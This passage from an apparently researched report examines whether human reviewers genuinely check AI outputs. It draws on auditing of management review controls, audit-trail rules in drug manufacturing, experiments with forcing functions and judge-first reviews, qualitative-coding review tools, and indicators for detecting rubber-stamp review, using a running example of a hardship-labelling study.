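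These questions can expose a weak control even when the reviewer is conscientious. Suppose quarterly sales are forecast at $200 million and the director investigates only differences of more than 5 per cent from the forecast. A $9 million error would not be investigated. If one region's sales were overstated by $15 million and another's understated by the same amount, the total would still match the forecast. R.K. would have the same problem if they reviewed only the headline count in the hardship study, where the false alarms and misses cancelled out.

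The PCAOB's auditing standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff about the control produces the least, followed by watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. An auditor of R.K.'s review could look for notes and corrections, but would learn more by comparing some of the approved labels with their segments.

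A quarter when the director found nothing unusual is as hard to interpret as a low override rate. The auditor can learn more from a quarter when the director noticed a wrong figure, because the investigation should have left emails, calculations or a corrected entry.

When the PCAOB inspected 309 audits in 2010, it found that in 46 of them, or 15 per cent, the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on internal controls. Inadequate testing of management review controls was among the most common problems. The PCAOB selects many audits because they seem risky, so the percentage doesn't apply to audits in general. It also measures auditors' failures, and some of the managers they assessed may have reviewed the figures carefully. The PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2021 Inspection Observations* (2022) still listed the auditing of internal controls as a common area of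 deficiency.

### Reviewing the audit trail in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have to review audit trails as well as keep them. When a laboratory tests a batch of tablets, its software can record every result and every change or deletion. A chemist could repeat a failed test until the batch passed and report only the last result. The report would look normal, so a reviewer would have to open the audit trail to find the earlier failures.

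Annex 11 of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice covers computer systems. The 2011 version tells companies to consider, according to the risk, whether a system should record all relevant changes and deletions in an audit trail. Staff should document the reason for each change or deletion, and the company should keep the audit trail intelligible and review it regularly.

The US regulation on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect, but does not itself require companies to review them. It also requires an electronic signature to state its meaning, such as "review" or "approval". R.K. could meet that requirement by adding "reviewed" to the initials, without opening any segments.

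The FDA derives the duty to review audit trails from its manufacturing rules. Its 2018 guidance on data integrity compares this review to assessing crossed-out entries on paper. The people who review a record should also review the changes to it, just as often. If the rules require a review before the company releases a batch, reviewers must also check the audit trail by then.

This duty is manageable partly because reviewers can concentrate on changes, deletions and repeated tests. The hardship team could use the same approach to find out whether someone had tried five prompts and reported only the result showing the most hardship. This would not help with row 4,217, which nobody had edited or rerun, because the trail is the same whether the model reads a segment correctly or misreads it.

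The European Commission's draft revision of Annex 11, published in July 2025, gives more detailed instructions, such as that reviewers should not have been directly involved in the work they check. A companion draft on AI, Annex 22, covers models that support human decisions. If a company tests such a model less thoroughly because a person reviews its output, it would have to keep records of that review, and the person might have to check every output.

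A review also depends on the completeness of the record. When the FDA inspected an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India in late 2022, its investigators found plastic bags full of torn and shredded documents, and an analyst admitted pouring acid on other documents. A reviewer given only the surviving documents could have read them carefully and signed in good faith.

### When proof of review becomes paperwork

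Judges and auditors look for similar evidence that the reviewer had the competence and authority to change the result, saw the relevant material, and acted in time. They also value the traces that a real review, unlike R.K.'s click, is likely to leave, such as an interview with a driver or an explanation for an unexpected sales figure.

Most of this evidence concerns how people carried out a review, and an organisation could supply all of it without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch. Auditors come closest to asking about this share, because they have to judge whether a control would detect a misstatement large enough to matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control" by making people responsible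 for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Once people know what counts as proof, they can produce it without doing the review. If the hardship team required a note on every row, R.K. could have a language model write all 10,000, each mentioning a detail from the segment. An Uber employee could read interview questions from a script, and a finance director could write up one harmless discrepancy every quarter for the auditor to find. We would expect this from Power's account of organisations that make themselves easier to audit. The requirement would also add work for honest reviewers. At 30 seconds a note, R.K. would spend 83 hours writing notes, on top of the 167 hours needed to check the rows.

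When someone else repeats part of the review, as a colleague could by checking a sample of R.K.'s rows, the result is harder to fake because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer wrote down.

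## Experiments on making reviewers engage

Better proof of review would show whether R.K. had read a segment, but it would not make R.K. read it. Researchers have therefore tried changing the review itself and measured whether people then accept fewer wrong outputs, with modest results so far. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance and listed explanations, statements of uncertainty and cognitive forcing functions among the emerging remedies. Welzel and Vincent (2026) credited such changes with "some success".

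Forcing functions come from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause makes doctors stop and think while they are deciding. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that these steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance does.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which training alone did not protect doctors from a model's errors. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained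 physicians would have done worse.

### Judging before seeing the answer

One way to counter confirmation bias is a judge-first design, in which R.K. reads the segment and records a label before seeing the model's.

This turns errors into disagreements that software can find. Suppose R.K. labels 1,000 random rows this way, correctly labels 32 of the 40 that the model got wrong, and mislabels 3 per cent of the rest. R.K. and the model will disagree on about 61 rows, and the model will be wrong on 32 of them. R.K. can reread those 61 segments in an hour. Both will be wrong on another eight rows, which won't show up as disagreements.

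The design is also harder to complete just by clicking. If R.K. typed "no" every time, the log would record no hardship in 1,000 segments. But R.K. has to code every row by hand, and doing this for all 10,000 would leave little reason to use a model. The design therefore suits a sample better than a whole run.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much it matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment also judged first, and they were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone. That experiment had no group that saw the answer first, so judging first may still have helped a little.

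Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders directly. They recruited 70 US physicians to diagnose difficult cases from real patients, and randomly assigned each session to one order. In the AI-first sessions, physicians could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. In the judge-first sessions, they first used ordinary references to write down their own diagnoses, evidence and next steps. They then gave these to the AI, which offered its own view and summarised where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. Finally, they had to decide whether to keep or revise their answers. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

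| | AI first | Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The judge-first physicians had averaged 75 per cent before they saw the AI's view, so the AI helped them. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant.

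The result is weaker evidence against judge-first designs than it looks. The AI's answers scored 87 or 90 per cent (the article gives both figures), so physicians who relied on it usually gained. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in those answers. Judging first is meant to protect people when the AI is wrong, so a trial in which the AI is usually right mostly measures the drawbacks of judging first.

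The judge-first group took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group, or about 15 per cent. This comparison excludes six judge-first physicians who did not always follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers.

Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the physicians' answers influenced the AI, although they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers. A second opinion adds little if it copies the first. The hardship team can avoid this problem because the model labels every segment before R.K. starts, but if the team ran the model again, it would have to keep R.K.'s labels out of the prompt.

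### Waiting for the answer, or asking for it

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general view of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis, rarely assessing each recommendation separately. People then take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. To interrupt this habit, the researchers tested three forcing functions: a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, a button that people had to press to see it, and a version in which people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion.

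The 199 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph and suggested replacing something else.

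The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that something was missing. Similarly, the justification in row 4,217 leaves out whose rent it was. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, some went through a forcing function, and some had no AI. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient.

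| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, and people who stopped following the AI's wrong answers mostly found the right ones. But on questions the AI got wrong, people given forcing functions still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people judge first over making them wait.

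Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with an immediate explanation and 67 per cent with a forcing function. Per 100 questions, the forcing functions gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. People became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (signal detection sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more inclined to reject both (the criterion, c, fell from about 0.5 to 0.2). These are rough estimates, because the published figures are statistically adjusted and the five-point loss could be due to chance.

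If the same changes carried over to the hardship labels, where the error rate is lower, R.K. would correct 64 more of the 400 wrong labels but spoil 480 more of the 9,600 correct ones. The forcing function would reduce total errors only among rows where at least 24 per cent of labels were wrong. It would therefore help with the 90 rows on which the two runs disagree, where half the labels are wrong, but not with the 1,000 "yes" labels, where a fifth are wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective forcing functions for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

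#### Who benefited, and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying mental effort. They split the participants at the midpoint and concluded that forcing functions mainly helped people who scored high. When the AI was wrong, the share of high scorers who got both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among low scorers it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

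On the ingredient alone, however, the gains were much closer, and both were significant, from 8 to 29 per cent for high scorers and from 9 to 26 per cent for low scorers. The inequality may therefore lie mainly in the harder second choice. Also, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't prove that the gains differ. The hardship team would therefore have weak grounds for choosing reviewers by personality.

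People rated the forcing functions as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. But high scorers, who gained most, trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less.

The researchers also found that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. They interpret this as a trade-off between designs that work and designs that people accept. Another explanation is that some people trust AI whatever the design, and so accept more of its mistakes.

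Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A manager who introduces a forcing function can therefore expect requests to remove it. In many programs, users can also switch such steps off themselves, as many Claude Code users have done with permission checks.

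Reviewers can also easily waste a wait. A 30-second wait before each of 10,000 labels adds up to 83 hours. R.K. could do half of the checking in that time by reading the segments before the labels appear, but if R.K. answered email instead, the team would be paying for hours that didn't go into checking. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, and people who expect to finish soon may tolerate a wait that would make a full-time reviewer switch to another task.

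### Answering a question about the output

Unlike a pause, a question can direct people to the part of the output most likely to be wrong. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested this with 214 people, most in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising council meeting minutes. For each task, they saw the source material, a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed the plan.

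Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts repeated the errors. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. They could earn a bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the feedback identified it.

| Group | People | What they had to do before giving feedback |
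|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group the highest. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, and the test result implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound drafts, though that difference could be due to chance. Together, these results suggest that reviewers in the assumptions group were better at telling sound drafts from flawed ones, rather than more suspicious of all drafts.

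The researchers conclude that the assumptions questions were the most effective way to reduce overreliance. Their comparisons support only the narrower conclusion that these questions worked better than what-if questions. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed" in overreliance or overall accuracy. People who answered both kinds of question did not do significantly better than those who answered one kind or none.

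A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for participants' characteristics, ranks the groups in the opposite order. Adjusted accuracy was 33 per cent for the assumptions group, 42 per cent for both, 52 per cent for no question and 58 per cent for what-if. People also did better on tasks with planted errors in this analysis, whereas they did worse on them in the unadjusted scores.

A coding mistake would explain both reversals. If the analysis swapped the labels for right and wrong judgements, these percentages are error rates, and the assumptions questions may have helped considerably. Checking this would require rerunning the analysis on the original data.

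Uneven dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn and attribute the uneven group sizes to participants who left before the end. If the groups started out equal, at least 15 people, or at least a quarter of its members, left the assumptions group. If the less patient people left, those who remained would have caught more errors whichever question they were asked. However, nearly everyone stayed in the group that answered both questions, so the assumptions question itself may not have driven people away.

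The questions took little mental effort. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and people found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. The researchers say people found the what-if questions most helpful, but people rated the combination significantly higher than either question alone, and the ratings for the two single questions did not differ significantly.

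Interviews with another 12 people give some idea of how the questions worked. Seven had not looked at the source material before seeing the AI's plan and draft. People often went back to it while answering the questions, including some who had barely looked at it before. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start. When prompted to name an assumption, this person scrutinised the plan in the strict sense, noticing that it seemed to rely on information missing from the source.

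For the hardship team, a question about assumptions would fit best when someone is writing the prompt. Asking "What does this prompt assume about who belongs to the household?" might expose the problem with relatives before the model labels anything. Asking the same question 10,000 times would be tedious, and each row needs a more specific one anyway. For row 4,217, it could be "Whose rent went unpaid?", which R.K. could not answer from the justification.

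That question also has a right answer, which the software could check. The questions in the experiment had no right answer, so people could proceed with any reply. But someone has to write a question for each row. If a model writes them, it might misread the segment and produce "Why was the speaker unable to pay the rent?" R.K. would then look for a reason instead of noticing the sister.

Asking people directly whether an output is wrong is itself a strong forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues make this point about experiments in which participants assess an AI instead of using it for a task. Such experiments, including Park and colleagues', probably overstate how much people notice in ordinary work.

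### Answering for accuracy

Reviewers may also look harder if they expect someone to hold them responsible, as the theory of accountability predicts. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested this for automated advice in *Accountability and automation bias*. Participants performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted. The researchers told some participants that they would have to account for their performance, and varied which part they would have to account for.

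People who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had not reported and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. Accountability for other aspects of the task, such as response speed, did not have this benefit.

What a manager asks about therefore matters. Cigna's monthly scorecard made medical directors accountable for speed, whereas R.K. would have to answer for accuracy if a colleague asked about a sample of approved rows.

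However, accountable reviewers might follow fewer wrong recommendations without getting better at telling them from right ones. They might overrule more advice to be safe, including correct advice. In the hardship study, the colleague's sample would show this if the colleague counted the correct labels R.K. had changed as well as the errors R.K. had missed.

Professional pilots responded differently from Skitka and colleagues' participants. In an earlier simulator study (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, in which case a manager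 could not produce the same effect by telling staff they are accountable.

Neither study involved written output from a language model. A pilot can compare an alarm with a gauge in a second or two, while R.K. needs a minute for each segment. Making R.K. accountable for 10,000 rows by Friday would provide a strong motive to check them but not enough time to do it.

### Making the check cheaper

The approaches so far try to get more effort out of the reviewer, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues tested what happens when checking takes less effort. Across five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze.

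The AI named a maze's exit, and in some conditions an explanation showed the route to it. Checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is quicker than solving a large maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard. When it was easy, people could solve it themselves almost as quickly as they could check the route, and the explanation made little difference. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance, which supports the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

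Recchia and colleagues had found no obvious benefit from paying for correct answers. The two results are compatible if extra effort helps only when people can check the answer. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but a non-expert may spend 20 minutes on a contract law question without finding the flaw.

The maze explanations should also have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because they made the flaw in a wrong route easy to see, and a correct route had no such flaw. Most explanations by language models don't expose errors this way. A paragraph arguing for a wrong answer looks much like one arguing for a right answer, and the reader still has to look up the facts. The explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* had this weakness, and most participants never opened the links that would have made checking easier.

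If the relevant sentence appeared beside the label, reviewers wouldn't even need to click. Suppose the hardship software highlighted the words "It was my sister who couldn't pay the rent", which cut the time for a check from a minute to 15 seconds. Under the cost model, checking a row would then be worthwhile if a missed error would take up at least about 8 minutes of R.K.'s time, compared with 31 without the highlight.

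The saving depends on what the software highlights. If it highlighted only "couldn't pay the rent that winter", R.K. could read those words in 15 seconds and learn nothing about the sister. If highlights like this reduced the share of errors R.K. noticed from four in five to one in five, the threshold would return to 31 minutes, because R.K. would get through the rows four times as fast but catch a quarter as many errors. A team that tests highlighting should therefore measure both the time reviewers save and how many seeded errors they catch. In at least some of those errors, the decisive words should lie outside the highlight.

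### After the first hour

The meal, plan and diagnosis experiments each took participants an hour or less. R.K.'s review would last weeks, and a step that interrupts a habit at first may become part of the habit within days. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they were answering plain permission requests. One-hour experiments can't show whether a question or a wait would hold people's attention for longer.

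One encouraging result of the plan experiment is that the assumptions group chose to answer about several steps in each plan on average, although they had to answer about only one. At that stage, then, they were not just trying to get past the question. However, they had only five tasks and the prospect of a bonus, which may have made them more willing to do extra work.

Requests for written reasons may lose their effect fastest, because people can reuse an answer. Counting identical sentences would catch exact copies but miss small variations. A colleague could instead take 20 of R.K.'s reasons for "yes" labels, shuffle them, and try to match each one to its segment. Most matches would be easy if R.K. had written about each particular segment. If the reasons were stock phrases, the colleague would average about one correct match in 20, the same as guessing. The test does not show that a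 reason is right, and a reviewer could pass it by having a model write the reasons.

The team can use seeded errors to measure whether reviewers keep detecting errors over time. If R.K. caught 60 per cent of them in the first week and the true rate later fell to 40 per cent, the team would need about 95 seeded errors in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the decline. At one seeded error in every 20 rows, that is about 1,900 rows, or 32 hours of checking, per period. To learn whether the forcing function had slowed the decline, the team would also need reviewers working without it over the same weeks.

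## Workflows proposed for analysis pipelines

Trials of forcing functions usually change one step of a review and hold the rest constant. People who build analysis pipelines have to arrange many steps at once, and they have mostly tested whether users find the pipeline quick, useful or trustworthy. No study of the tools described here planted errors to see whether reviewers would catch them.

### Tools that draft codes for researchers

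MindCoder, a web application presented in *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), uses GPT-5 to draft an analysis of interviews and other texts. The model cuts the text into pieces, groups similar pieces under codes and groups the codes into themes. The reviewer then sees a panel headed "What LLM Did" that explains the grouping, and a self-critique that sorts the codes into most confident, less confident and ambiguous. The reviewer can open the original passages, rename codes, write a new prompt and record reasons in a memo. MindCoder marks changed codes as "user edited" and saves the prompts, settings and memos with the finished codebook.

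A reviewer can also skip all these steps and save the draft unchanged. Practitioners whom Gao and colleagues interviewed during the design wanted this option because they sometimes needed only a starting point for discussion. They also disliked checking the model's text against the data, so the researchers automated that check and defined the human's role as interpreting rather than validating.

The software's check is much narrower than scrutiny. It traces coded passages back to the source and shows how much of the text the codes cover. In a technical test, Gao and colleagues measured the word overlap between coded passages and the original documents. It averaged 89.6 per cent, but only 66.3 per cent for meeting transcripts, which they attribute to filler and loose phrasing. Word overlap doesn't measure whether a passage is coded correctly. A tool could keep every word of the segment in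 row 4,217, including the mention of the sister, and still code it as the speaker's own hardship.

Twelve people spent about 25 minutes each with MindCoder and Atlas.ti, a commercial program that also drafts codes with a language model, building a codebook with each tool. Their questionnaire answers about the two tools did not differ significantly. One participant found the model's rationales useful but did not expect to read them all when short of time. Another, a novice, questioned whether they needed to intervene much because the codes were so detailed.

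Two outside raters scored MindCoder's codebooks significantly higher on all six questions, which covered qualities such as credibility and clarity. The raters did not know which tool the researchers had built, but MindCoder's codebooks also contained a map of the themes and a history of the analyst's prompts and memos. This fuller record may have raised the scores whether or not the analyst had corrected anything. Gao and colleagues recommend that developers provide such evidence even if analysts do not consult it, so that analysts know it is available. That advice carries a risk because, in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, links to sources made people more confident in wrong answers even though most never opened one.

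DeTAILS, a desktop program for analysing online discussions (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025), involves the researcher at more points. The researcher first supplies research questions and relevant papers, then chooses among concepts the model suggests and edits their definitions. The model codes some of the posts, the researcher inspects the quotations and revises the codebook, and the model applies the revised version to the rest. Finally, the researcher reviews groups of codes and the themes built from them. The software deletes any quotation that does not appear word for word in the source. This removes invented quotations, but a real one, such as "couldn't pay the rent that winter", would pass even if it did not support the code assigned to it.

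Eighteen researchers each used DeTAILS on 30 Reddit posts and their comments. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's output at each stage with the participant's final version. Their measure, F1, combines the share of the model's items that the participant kept with the share of the final items that came from the model, so a score of 1 means the participant changed nothing.

| Stage | Average F1 |
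|---|---|
| Suggested concepts | 0.86 |
| Definitions of concepts | 0.98 |
| Codes for the first posts | 0.90 |
| Codes for the remaining posts | 0.97 |
| Groups of codes | 0.90 |
| Themes | 1.00 |

At the last stage, no participant changed anything that F1 counts. The scores, which Sharma and colleagues describe as strong alignment, are as ambiguous as a very low override rate. The themes may have been good, or people near the end of a two-hour session may have accepted whatever they saw. Participants finished in about 33 minutes, whereas Sharma and colleagues say manual analysis typically takes seven to eight hours.

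Some participants did check the output. One accepted a code but objected that the quotation did not fit it, and another said she would spend about a week checking the output before using it in a study. Sharma and colleagues warn that fluent output can lead people, especially novices, to trust it too much. They also regret that participants reflected mainly on the model's suggestions and less on their own assumptions. For the hardship team, checking the model's suggestions would be the right priority, but the study did not measure how well participants checked them.

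### Hiding where a judgement came from

QuanReview compares two finished sets of labels so that people can settle the differences. In *QuanReview*, Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to humanitarian documents in which people and the model GPT-4.1 had each labelled quantities, their units and the kind of event they described. For each conflict, the reviewer sees the source text with both versions highlighted. The versions appear in random order as Annotation 1 and Annotation 2, so that the reviewer is less likely to favour one because of its source. The reviewer can accept either version, combine parts of both, or flag the pair for someone to annotate again.

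The software sent 3,131 conflicts to eight reviewers. Of the 3,150 labels they settled, 83 per cent combined the human and model versions, 17 per cent kept the human version and fewer than 1 per cent kept the model's. Combining versions means choosing field by field, which is hard to do without thinking. The high share therefore suggests that reviewers looked at the details, but it does not show that they chose correctly.

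One reviewer changed the human version in 12 per cent of pairs and another in 71 per cent, though they had different documents. Five reviewers all judged the same 78 pairs, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.62 overall but only 0.23 for the kind of event. They agreed no better than chance on which pairs to flag, and 65 of the 78 were flagged by at least one reviewer. The lack of a flag from R.K. would therefore be poor evidence that a row was straightforward.

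Musacchio and colleagues did not also test the task with the versions labelled "human" and "model", so their study shows that reviewers can work with neutral labels but not that neutral labels reduce bias. Reviewers also saw only conflicts. The software automatically kept 792 records on which the person and the model agreed exactly, so any mistake they shared would have stayed in. The hardship team would have the same problem with the 355 errors that appeared in both of its runs.

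VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, offers a stricter way to keep judgements independent. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how a language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program works out what follows from them. The second step is reliable, but the translation may be wrong. The model sometimes reduced a rule such as "aged 18 to 65" to "at least 18", which would let a 70-year-old pass with a flawless derivation. The paper warns that reviewers may check the extracted evidence less carefully because the derivation looks like a formal proof.

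A panel of five differently prompted GPT-5 judges produced the reference answers for one of the tests, and the researchers audited those answers in two stages. A clinician first read a patient's description and a trial's criteria and recorded a verdict before seeing anyone else's. If the verdict differed from the panel's, the software reopened the case and showed the panel's verdict, the reasoning of all five judges, and one to three explanations from matching systems that agreed with the panel. The clinician then had to revise the verdict, stand by it or call the case ambiguous, and give a one-line reason. The instructions said that standing by a verdict was acceptable.

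The audit covered 32 pairs of patients and trials. After the second stage, agreement with the panel was 96.9 per cent if ambiguous cases counted as agreement, and 81.3 per cent if they counted as half agreement. Those percentages imply ten ambiguous cases and one outright disagreement, so the clinician must have disagreed with the panel on at least 11 of the 32 at first. This is not a typical rate of disagreement, because the sample deliberately included many cases that the matching systems had got wrong. But if the clinician had seen the panel's verdicts from the start, some of those disagreements might have gone unnoticed.

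The second stage could also push a reviewer towards changing a correct verdict, because every system explanation it showed supported the panel. The clinicians co-wrote the paper, and nobody compared the procedure with one that showed the panel's verdict first.

### A complete log with nothing to answer

*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* describes a more passive arrangement. The software cuts each scientific paper into passages of three to five sentences and selects those that seem relevant to the review's criteria. A language model then answers yes, no or maybe for each one, with a confidence score and an explanation. The log records every passage, score and explanation, so a reviewer can trace a decision back to the paper. The researchers intend the system to pass borderline cases to people, but do not specify any response a reviewer must give before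 the results count.

The researchers reviewed 636 of the model's judgements, along with its explanations, and agreed with 96 per cent. Yet the pipeline found that only 8 of the 16 test papers met all four criteria, when all 16 belonged in the review. The results are compatible because the 636 judgements, like the experts' clarity ratings, covered only passages the software had already selected. The test set also contained no papers that should have been excluded, so it could not show how often the pipeline wrongly includes a paper.

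The researchers acknowledge that explanations may anchor reviewers' judgments, and they call for studies of people using the system. A team could make the workflow more active by withholding the final list until someone has read a random sample of the rejected papers and recorded a verdict on each.

Scheurer, Porzel and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Hospital*, propose requiring approval earlier, when software suggests changes to research data. Their design preserves the raw data and alters a working copy only after a person has approved the change. Software can then replay the logged changes on the raw data to check that they produce the final version. A replay would expose an unrecorded edit, but it would not show whether the person had read the changes before approving them. Scheurer and colleagues have built a prototype and left its evaluation to later work.

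### What users say about oversight

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who both built and used systems of cooperating language models. Some wanted step-by-step traces to help developers find faults. Others wanted a plain statement of what a system could not do, which one participant said products very rarely provide. R.K. has no known fault to trace, so a statement of limits might be more useful to R.K., as it was to the intelligence analysts who learned how far their search tool looked.

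Specialised review tools may not reach many of the people who need them. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, interviewed 20 qualitative researchers in the summer of 2024. Fourteen were already exploring language models for collecting or analysing data, and they most often mentioned ChatGPT, a general chatbot with none of the checkpoints in DeTAILS or QuanReview. They also described a lack of norms and suitable tools.

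In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had psychologists and computer scientists in four workshops check an AI's grades before asking what would help them. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's characteristic mistakes, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

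The participants wanted a clear role, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to contribute meaningfully, and to have contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job design to produce 12 design considerations, but they have not tested whether following them helps reviewers find more errors. Work that reviewers enjoy could even lead them to find fewer errors, since someone who marks only the easy answers may enjoy the task but miss the mistakes in the difficult ones.

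Self-reported engagement can't show whether people checked an analysis, because they can think hard about it without comparing any decision with its source. An analyst might spend 20 minutes rearranging themes and truthfully report deep reflection, yet leave an incorrectly coded row unchanged. The MindCoder questionnaire results may reflect this difference. Nine participants said MindCoder encouraged them to reflect on the AI's results, compared with seven for Atlas.ti, but for engagement with the original data the figures were seven for MindCoder and nine for Atlas.ti. With only 12 participants, both differences could be due to chance.

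People also cannot report errors they did not notice, and they may behave differently when watched. In the DeTAILS sessions, a researcher observed participants, helped them and prompted them to reflect. R.K. would not have a researcher present during ordinary work. Gao and colleagues could have measured scrutiny by changing five codes in each draft so that they contradicted the text. Twelve participants would together have had 60 chances to correct an error with each tool, enough to reveal a large difference between MindCoder and Atlas.ti.

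### Indicators of effective review, and ways to game them

An organisation that cannot run an experiment still needs a way to tell whether its reviewers are actually checking the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article about AI in software security, lists conditions for effective oversight and an indicator for each. Four of the indicators would suit the hardship study, although people could game all of them.

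| Indicator | Warning sign | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | A low or falling share | Reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases or reject everything; managers plant only obvious mistakes |
| Typical review time, compared with the time available and needed | Reviews too short for a real check | Reviewers leave cases open while doing something else |
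| Judgements recorded before the machine's verdict appears, and how often they disagree with it | Missing judgements, or almost no disagreement | Reviewers enter the commonest answer, look up the verdict elsewhere or ask another model |
| Override rate, compared with the machine's known error rate | No changes despite known errors | Reviewers change the expected number of outputs at random |

If R.K. had to record a label before seeing the model's and typed "no" every time, R.K. would disagree with the model on 10 per cent of rows. R.K. would then look more independent than the careful reviewer in the earlier judge-first example, who would be expected to disagree on 6 per cent.

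A target for overrides could do more damage. If R.K. changed 400 rows at random to match the model's error rate, R.K. would correct about 16 wrong labels and spoil 384 correct ones, raising the number of errors from 400 to 768.

Several indicators together are harder to game than one. For example, a reviewer who rejected every label would catch all the seeded errors, but would also have an override rate of 100 per cent. Someone other than the reviewer and the reviewer's manager should choose the seeded errors, since both benefit from a high score.

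Even an honest catch rate can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

ρ = share of the machine's own errors missed / share of independently planted errors missed

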